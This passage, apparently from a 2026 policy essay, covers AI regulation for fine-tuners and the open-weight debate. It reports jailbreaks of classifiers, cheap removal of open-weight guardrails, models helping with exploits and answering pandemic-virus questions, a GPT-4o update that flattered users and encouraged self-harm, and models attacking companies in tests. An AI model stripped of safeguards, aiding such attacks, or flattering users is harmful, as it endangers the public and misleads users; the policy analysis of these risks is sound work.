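OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted access programme only after the breach. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said no frontier company offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Her claim was a little unfair to OpenAI, because its programme was already running, but the programme does little for a company that has not joined before an attack. Even a two-day decision, Anthropic's current target, would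 take up about half of an attack as long as the one on Hugging Face.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach for security executives, wrote in a post for SANS, a security training institute, that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is surely right about the first night of an incident, at least for organisations that can afford the hardware.

To avoid another dispute like the one in June, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It asks four questions about a jailbreak:

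- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that severity ratings run from CJS-0 for informative findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Anthropic published the draft framework with a list of what Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to stop, which should help testers tell a real bypass from permitted behaviour.

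The answer to the first question can change over time. SecurityBrief UK describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A model that found it before the public knew about it would have greatly helped attackers. Today ordinary scanners can find it, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it gives attackers nothing new.

Amazon's finding would probably rate low on this scale, because weaker models could do the same things. If officials and Anthropic had shared a scale in June, they could at least have argued about the same question. But Anthropic began drafting this one after losing its model over a finding it considered minor, so it is not neutral about where the thresholds should go. The draft also does not bind any government. Because the scale measures a jailbreak against what is already widely available, every release of a capable model with weak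 guardrails makes the next bypass of Fable 5 look less serious.

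## Which laws reach independent developers and fine-tuners?

The June order applied to a single company. Most AI safety laws apply to anyone who trains a large enough model, with size usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed during training. American lawmakers have set these thresholds too high to cover ordinary fine-tuners. But a law could still hurt fine-tuners if it discouraged big companies from publishing model weights. In the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, people on each side often treated the worry about regulating fine-tuners directly and the worry about losing access to open weights as one.

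### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, and lawmakers passed it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill banned release if the risk was unreasonable, and it required yearly outside audits from 2026.

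If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million, not including any damages.

A fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model only if someone fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. Anyone who stayed under either figure was not a "developer" and had no duties.

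### Objections to earlier drafts

The best-known objections predate that text. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, by Jeremy Howard, responded to the April 2024 draft. Howard runs Answer.AI, a research lab, and co-wrote an influential early paper on fine-tuning language models. He argued that makers of general-purpose models, like makers of web browsers, cannot guarantee that their products will be used harmlessly, so liability would leave such models to companies with large legal teams. He also argued that researchers afraid of triggering the rules would censor themselves, and that AI would become less safe with fewer experts looking for problems and more control in a few companies. He wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses, such as those in health care, and leave development alone.

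The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* focused on two technical problems. The draft it addressed required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it, which is impossible once others have downloaded the weights. The draft also had a "limited duty exemption" for safer models, but developers had to decide before training whether a model qualified. A model lost the exemption if experts could fine-tune it to show a dangerous ability, and the Alliance thought almost no model could qualify. The Alliance had a good point, but its members include Meta and IBM, which publish weights and so also had money at stake.

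On August 8, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla (2024) sent lawmakers a more sympathetic letter. They supported the bill's aims and praised its plan for a public computing cluster. They objected that developers had to give a barely defined "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and that a new state agency could change the thresholds from 2027. They also thought the bill defined open-source models too narrowly, because many developers attach conditions to their releases to prevent misuse.

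Wiener amended the bill a week later, and by the end of August it had changed a good deal.

| Objection | Raised by | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Covers any model of "similar performance" to a 10²⁶ FLOP model, on undefined tests | AI Alliance | Dropped the performance test and required a training cost above $100 million |
| Developers cannot shut down copies they don't control | AI Alliance | Limited shutdown to copies the developer controls |
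| Almost no model could qualify for the exemption | AI Alliance | Dropped the exemption |
| "Reasonable assurance" is vague | Mozilla | Replaced it with "reasonable care", a common standard in negligence law |
| A new agency could change the thresholds | Mozilla | Gave the job to an existing agency, which could change the compute figures but not the dollar ones |
| Developers cannot control what users do | Howard, Mozilla | Limited to harms that the model caused or "materially enabled" |

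Howard's complaint about a broad definition had some basis because of the performance test. Developers get more out of the same computing power every year, so a university with a modest budget might eventually have matched the performance of a very large 2024 model and been covered.

Under the amended SB 1047, only a person's own spending counted toward the $10 million threshold for fine-tuners, and no agency could lower that amount. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a backer of the bill, explained the threshold in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He pointed out that someone who downloads a model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had.

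The newsletter Accountable AI's *SB 1047* agreed that the original shutdown rule was incompatible with open models, but said that many critics ignored the thresholds. It also argued that "reasonable care" was not too vague, because developers would not have to guarantee safety, only take the care expected of a normal organisation facing risks of that size. It went too far in saying that Meta would have to follow safety practices for its own model but would not be responsible for versions other people ran. The final bill did limit the shutdown duty this way, but developers still had to take reasonable care to stop modified copies from posing unreasonable risks, whoever ran them.

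Calvin answered that ordinary negligence law already works like this. If an attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch, the original developer did not materially enable the harm. That would protect a developer whose model added little to what attackers could already do, but it would offer less protection to a developer with an unusually capable model. Mozilla was not satisfied either, and warned on August 30 that the bill could still seriously harm open source.

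Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes part of his veto message. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he did not want a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also criticised the bill for covering only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is nearly the reverse of Howard's objection, since a law that addressed Newsom's criticism would have reached more small developers.

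### What applies in December 2026

After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill partly based on its advice, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but it sets no particular standard for them to meet and does not require a shutdown switch.

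SB 53 is also clearer than its predecessor about fine-tuners. Under its definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a person is a "frontier developer" only if they have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Downloading a model that someone else trained at that scale does not make a person a frontier developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and imposes similar duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with SB 53 and with SB 315, a bill that Illinois lawmakers passed in May. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Illinois also requires independent audits.

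Congress may replace all three. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would put the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and block state laws on model development for three years. It would also require large developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work.

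According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), most of the controversy over the bill was about overriding state laws. An industry group also objected that audits could expose trade secrets. None of the critics quoted in the article mentioned fine-tuners or open models, which had dominated the debate two years earlier.

In July the sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors developed it as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's official outline, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no longer includes model access for open-source maintainers and names the California, New York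 and Illinois laws as ones the bill is meant to override. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23.

The European Union's AI Act covers much smaller developers. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under guidelines the European Commission published that July, a model that can generate text usually counts as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the American figure. Its provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

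Providers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify, so a nonprofit that restricts its model out of caution can have more paperwork than one that doesn't. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

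Under a separate Commission test, people who modify someone else's model become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original, and they are then responsible only for what they changed. The Act does not cover models built and used solely for scientific research.

| Law | Who is covered | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of covered models | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million; for fine-tuners, 3×10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million | Safety protocol, testing, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk |
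| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | 10²⁶ FLOP; large means over $500 million in yearly revenue | Report on each new model, incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with revenue deciding who is large | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports and a register of large developers |
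| EU AI Act (model rules in force) | Providers of general-purpose models, and some modifiers | About 10²³ FLOP; for modifiers, a third of the original's compute | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary; above 10²⁵ FLOP, also risk testing, security and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Frontier developers, in three tiers | 10²⁶ FLOP; over three years, large means $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and very large means $5 billion and $10 billion | Report on each new model, incident reports; large developers add a safety framework and yearly audit, and very large ones a licensed outside verifier |

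The June draft exempted developers with $50 million or less in revenue from even the lowest tier. The bill as introduced dropped that exemption, so a nonprofit with no revenue would have to publish reports if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, though few nonprofits could pay for the training.

### How far a fine-tuner is from the line

A rule of thumb gives the computing power that training takes:

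compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples, as many as in the original emergent misalignment experiment, and each example has 500 tokens. That makes 3 million tokens, so:

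6 × 32 billion × 3 million ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning was about 50 million times higher. To reach it with this model, the fine-tuner would need to train on around 156 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as much text as Meta used to train Llama-3 from scratch. Even then, the bill would have covered the fine-tuned model only if it covered the original.

The example's cost is also far below the $10 million threshold. A modern graphics card that performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish the work in 24 minutes, which would cost $1.20 if the card rents for $3 an hour. At the same rates, reaching the 3×10²⁵ FLOP line would cost about $62 million, so the $10 million condition would not have mattered at first. It was included in case the state agency later lowered the compute figure. At these prices, $10 million buys about 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP, 8 million times more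 than the example needs.

The European test is even simpler to apply because the number of parameters cancels out, leaving only the tokens to compare. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to become a provider, and the example uses 3 million.

Training a model from scratch, however, can cross the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold. A 7-billion-parameter model does so after about 2.4 trillion tokens, and a well-funded nonprofit or a group of universities can afford that much training. These groups build the fully open models, with public training data, that are needed to study some safety questions. They may have legal duties in Europe, though the exemptions for open-source releases and scientific research remove many of them.

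### Direct and indirect burdens

A law burdens fine-tuners directly when they have to file reports, pay auditors or risk fines themselves. Based on the figures above, neither SB 1047 nor any of the later laws would directly burden a volunteer with a few graphics cards. Howard's fear that the rules would fall on ordinary open-source developers was reasonable in April 2024, but it no longer applied to the bill that reached Newsom.

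The indirect burden on fine-tuners is harder to dismiss. Under SB 1047, a company that trains a covered model has to take reasonable care that modified copies do not pose unreasonable risks. It can watch for misuse, fix problems and cut off bad customers if it keeps the model closed, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can cheaply strip out the guardrails. Publishing is therefore legally riskier, and the company's lawyers may well advise against it. Fine-tuners would then not get the model, even though they have no legal duties themselves.

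Supporters of such a law can fairly reply that this effect is intended, because a developer should keep a model's weights private if removing its guardrails would give strangers serious help with a biological weapon. The disagreement is over how many models are that dangerous and what researchers lose when companies withhold them. These questions were also central to the 2026 dispute over open weights.

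SB 1047 would not have affected existing open models. The AI Alliance acknowledged that no openly available model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, but feared that the bill would freeze open development at its 2024 level. Most research with open weights uses small models, so it would have continued. Research that needs a recent and very capable model would have suffered later.

The newer American laws put less pressure on developers who want to publish their weights. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so the developer must publish a new report with any risk assessments. Its security rules protect only "nonpublic" weights, so deliberately publishing weights does not violate them. A company that already tests its models could probably meet these requirements without much trouble.

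The bill's emergency powers could matter more. If the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend a model's release for 45 days at first and 90 days after a full finding, with the option to renew. The developer could demand a hearing, which Anthropic did not get before the June export controls. But officials cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so if an open model worried them, they would have a strong reason to act before its release.

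The FRONTIER Act would create work for startups that test models for a living, and would also regulate some of them. Large developers would need an auditor in which they have no financial interest, and could not tie payment to the result. The very largest would need a licensed verifier. To get a licence, a testing firm would have to submit its methods and prove its independence from the AI industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Small firms might struggle to meet these requirements, although anyone could still test models without a licence.

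SB 1047 would also have given testers some protection. Its whistleblower rules covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, so a developer could not have stopped them from reporting a danger to the attorney general.

### Wording that still causes doubt

Even people far below a law's threshold may worry if they cannot tell what counts toward it. SB 1047's confusing definition of a "covered model derivative" included copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out cheap fine-tuning, which is nearly all fine-tuning. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, because elsewhere the bill made developers assess the risk that people would remove a model's safeguards. A company deciding whether to publish weights would have had to guess how a court would resolve the contradiction.

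The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and it counts both original training and later fine-tuning toward a model's total. SB 53 makes clear that the person must have used that much computing power, but the FRONTIER Act leaves readers to infer it. The Act is surely not meant to cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model that a company trained with 2×10²⁶ FLOP, and one added sentence would make that clear.

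The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting rule is also ambiguous. Developers must report "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights, which most obviously covers a break-in at a lab. But many open-weight licences forbid certain changes, and a cautious lawyer might ask whether a hobbyist who breaks the licence has caused a reportable incident. State laws are less open to this reading because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, they require actual harm.

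In Europe, developers who modify a model may lack the information they need to work out whether they have legal duties. Many original developers do not disclose how much compute they used, and a modifier who cannot find or estimate the figure must instead compare its own compute against a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples falls far below both thresholds. But a hospital group that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of medical text would use 4.2×10²² FLOP, which is above the lower one. If the group knew that the original model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, it could show that its own training used less than 1% of the total compute and that it had no duties. If the original developer keeps that information secret, the group could face legal costs.

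Compute thresholds can also change. SB 1047 would have let an agency revise them every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise them, which would give small developers more certainty. But if companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not lower the thresholds to cover those models.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

Howard predicted that fear of SB 1047 would make researchers avoid promising work and drive talent out of California, but he offered no data. Accountable AI replied, also without data, that the big labs were too committed to the AI race to be scared off, just as strict European enforcement had not made social media companies give up their business models. That is plausible for OpenAI or Google, but a nonprofit could simply stop publishing.

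Nobody could observe the effects of a law that never came into force. SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months and applies to very few developers, so even a real drop in open releases would be hard to attribute to the law rather than to ordinary business decisions. Surveys of independent researchers might be more informative, especially if they covered which projects people had abandoned and why. The reports of self-censorship that Longpre and colleagues collected concern account bans by companies, so they don't help settle what effect legislation has.

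The clearest case of a company withholding weights over regulation is Meta's. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could read images then gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU. European fine-tuners lost legal access to a popular set of weights, even though no law had put duties on fine-tuners. However, Meta objected mainly to privacy rules on using Europeans' posts as training data, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not start until a year later.

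## Would restricting open models make AI safer or less safe?

Meta's licence kept one family of models out of Europe. In July 2026, officials in Washington discussed cutting off Americans' access to a much larger group, the Chinese open-weight models that many outside researchers had come to depend on.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and released its weights on July 27. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that one independent index ranked K3 second among all models, open or closed, and another ranked it third. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

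White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible and that the government might put companies on the Entity List, which would block Americans from using their technology without a government licence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, says the administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Officials had also looked at milder steps, such as purchasing rules and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

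The industry replied on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations. The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and cannot easily trace modified versions, but it opposes banning them. It argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that more people will find and fix flaws if they can examine the weights. It also asks the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to fund shared datasets and testing tools.

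Dario Amodei answered the letter on July 27 in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

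The two sides agreed on more than their quarrel suggested. Neither wanted a ban, and both wanted narrow legal remedies for illegitimate distillation. The letter even favours rigorous testing, though it doesn't ask the government to require such testing.

Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a cheap rival of similar quality threatens its prices. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American labs from competition but said this had never been his goal. Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, signed the letter a little late. Uren cites an anonymous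 source who told Axios, without naming them, that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

By mid-October, the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), and there has been no sign of a broad ban since. Sharma writes that every restriction Congress has enacted concerns the government's own purchases. One example is a defence bill that ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days. The government's voluntary safety review of frontier models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Beijing has reportedly considered export limits on its own companies' weights, which could cut off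 American researchers regardless of US policy.

### The argument against restriction

The claim that restricting open models would make AI less safe depends on four premises:

1. Outside work makes AI safer.
2. This work needs newly released, highly capable open models.
3. The rule in question would reduce the release of such models, or researchers' access to them.
4. The lost safety work would matter more than the harm prevented.

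The conclusion needs all four. The industry letter argues mostly for the first, which is also the easiest to defend.

Outside groups discovered emergent misalignment, built widely used testing software and showed that filtered training data can keep a model ignorant of dangerous biology. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models itself, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. Attackers could read the same research, but without it, developers who believed that refusals were a solid defence would have been worse off.

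The letter also compares open weights to open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison is weakest for repairs. People running vulnerable software have a reason to update because the flaw mainly endangers them, whereas an attacker with a model that helps with cyberattacks endangers others and has a reason to keep it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. After outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

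Most published safety work has not needed a frontier model. Much of it uses older weights, which nobody can take back from the people who have downloaded them, so a new restriction would leave most of this work intact. The restriction could still make old models harder to find. If American sites became liable for hosting Chinese weights, they would probably take down the existing ones too, and a student starting next year would not already have a copy.

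Some research does need recent models. Researchers cannot learn from a weak model how a strong one would sabotage a task or behave when it recognises a test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also cites evidence that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous abilities increase when its safeguards are removed. Researchers who tested only small, old models would therefore underestimate the danger of large ones. Defenders need recent models as well. Hugging Face investigated its breach with a model that was only weeks old.

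A freeze on new open models would do little damage to outside safety research in its first months, but more each year as closed models moved further ahead of the ones outsiders could study.

### Would a rule reduce releases?

Washington can stop American websites and cloud companies from offering Moonshot's weights, but it cannot stop Moonshot from publishing them in China. A ban would therefore mainly affect people who obey American law. American researchers would lose some of the most popular models in science, while researchers in Europe and Asia could keep using them.

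An article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States probably wouldn't slow China, and that governments, universities and startups elsewhere would build on Chinese models instead. This is plausible because few of them can afford to train their own models.

A testing requirement would not necessarily reduce releases much. Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models after running its own tests, giving four outside organisations early access and studying versions trained to comply with harmful requests. But Inkling is not a frontier model, and the company found it comparable to open models already available. A developer with a stronger model could face longer testing and results that weigh against release.

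Companies also stop publishing weights for reasons unrelated to safety law. Sharma writes that Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Either company could stop releasing weights if it found a more profitable plan, even without any new rule.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, people who think frontier development is moving too fast have a safety reason to welcome open weights.

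### The harm a restriction might prevent

When the owner of a closed model discovers misuse, it can ban the user, add a filter or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot see who is using that copy or for what. People can also remove an open-weight model's guardrails with modest effort. A skilled team can publish its altered version, which people with no technical ability can then download.

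Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Rules aimed at the largest language models would not affect these generators, because they are a different kind of model and are already in circulation.

For cyberattacks, the best evidence on K3 comes from a British and an American institute, UK AISI and CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the earlier Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, the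 most serious outcome, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

K3 was well behind the frontier, but the scores understate its value to an attacker. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, while the public versions have them on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits or attacks. A weaker model that always helps may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses.

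Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but at that price an attacker can afford many attempts.

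A few months can be enough to find and patch many software vulnerabilities. Amodei worries that biology will be different. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a delay of several months would hardly help. He presents this as a worry to be settled by testing, and the public evidence is thin. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but that doesn't show whether a novice could have succeeded with the answer.

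The case for restricting open models is mostly about misuse. The risk management framework that the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI leaves out loss of control because its contributors found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Of the known 2026 incidents in which models attacked real companies during tests, the most serious involved closed models.

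How much harm a restriction prevents also depends on what attackers can already get. Withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one, and Thinking Machines relied on this reasoning when it released Inkling. But small increases in risk can compound when every developer reasons this way. If each new model raises the chance of a successful attack by 5% over the last one, the chance is 63% higher after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no single release looked reckless. The framework therefore recommends periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

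Nobody has measured on a common scale how much research restrictions would prevent and how much harm they would avert, but the extreme cases are fairly clear. Restricting a model like Inkling would hinder some research but barely hinder attackers. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, it is hard to imagine research valuable enough to justify publishing its weights. Most of the disagreement is about how soon open models will reach that capability and whether anyone will know in time.

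### What developers can do and what remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in making open-weight models safer, covering every stage from choosing training data to tracing copies after release.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove. Open release is most frightening in biology, where Thinking Machines suspects that filtering can work well because a model learns protocols and experimental results from particular documents and cannot easily work them out by reasoning.

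*Deep Ignorance* found gaps in filtering, and a very capable model might also rediscover what the filter removed. Researchers don't know whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filters. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until after a long training run, and starting again is expensive.

The more robust safeguards added after training tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency, and independent testers have still undone them.

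A test of an open-weight model has to cover the versions that other people could make from it. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had tested modified versions before release and published the results. Thinking Machines has since done the same for its two models, and found that removing their refusals gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what other open models offered. There is still no standard set of modifications to test, and testing every possible one would cost too much.

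A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and constant communication with the servers makes the model slow. Encryption could let people run a model without reading its weights, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current ones. For models already in circulation, researchers can hide identifying marks in the weights or infer which original a modified copy came from. These methods help investigators after something has gone wrong, but a determined person can defeat them.

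The framework turns all this into a procedure for deciding on release. Developers sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified copies | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend release |

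An open-weight model should enter a stricter zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer has to assume that the model's safeguards will disappear. If the developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it can only warn people and help them defend themselves.

### How the options would affect outside research

| Option | Likely effect on outside research | Main weakness |
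|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | American researchers lose new, capable weights; others keep them | Attackers abroad can still download them |
| Required tests above a capability threshold | Some delay; no weights from models that fail | No agreed tests, and other countries have to take part |
| Staged release | Vetted researchers start early; everyone else waits | No agreement on what evidence justifies the next stage |
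| Exemptions for small developers | Small groups avoid paperwork | A cheaply trained model can still be dangerous |
| Vetted access to closed models | A few researchers can study the strongest models | The company chooses them and can withdraw access |

A ban on Chinese models looks like the worst of these restrictions for safety research. It would select models by country of origin, so it would remove harmless Chinese models and leave dangerous American ones available. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful.

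MacCarthy also opposes a general ban but thinks governments could enforce one against particular models that fail a safety assessment. Most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law applies to both. He compares this to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns. His argument is strongest for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can still work once developers have lost control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. None of these controls would stop a well-funded group abroad with its own computers.

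Mandatory testing above a capability threshold would do much less damage to research. The proposals Amodei endorses would exempt universities and startups with weaker models. Outside testers would get more work, and the results would give everyone better evidence about the premises above. Such tests are feasible, since the British and American institutes assessed K3 before its weights were released. However, they ran only some of their tests and had no power to stop the release.

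Amodei does not say in his post what should happen to a model that fails testing. MacCarthy says reviews are effective only if the government can ban models that fail. A testing rule is therefore a conditional ban, and its effect on research depends on where officials set the pass mark. The rule also needs China's cooperation to cover models like K3. Amodei thinks cooperation on biological weapons is possible because they threaten China too.

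Staged release keeps more of the benefits of openness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety, rather than a choice between fully open and fully closed. Z.ai tried a version of this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It had vetted security partners test the model first, then gave wider access through an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to interpretability research, but an indefinite one would amount to keeping the model closed. Thinking Machines says that its stages need not end with published weights, and that it has yet to decide what evidence should move a model to the next stage.

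Between these stages, a company can let customers fine-tune a model on its servers while monitoring for misuse. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend the idea. Researchers could run many fine-tuning experiments this way, including some that closed models rarely allow, but they would again depend on a service that its owner can shut down.

Exemptions for small developers protect volunteers and nonprofits from direct legal duties, as the American compute thresholds already do, but they don't give anyone a capable model to study. They can also let dangerous models through, because distillation produces a strong model with far less compute than training from scratch. A rule that counts only the developer's own compute could exempt a model that a test of its abilities would catch.

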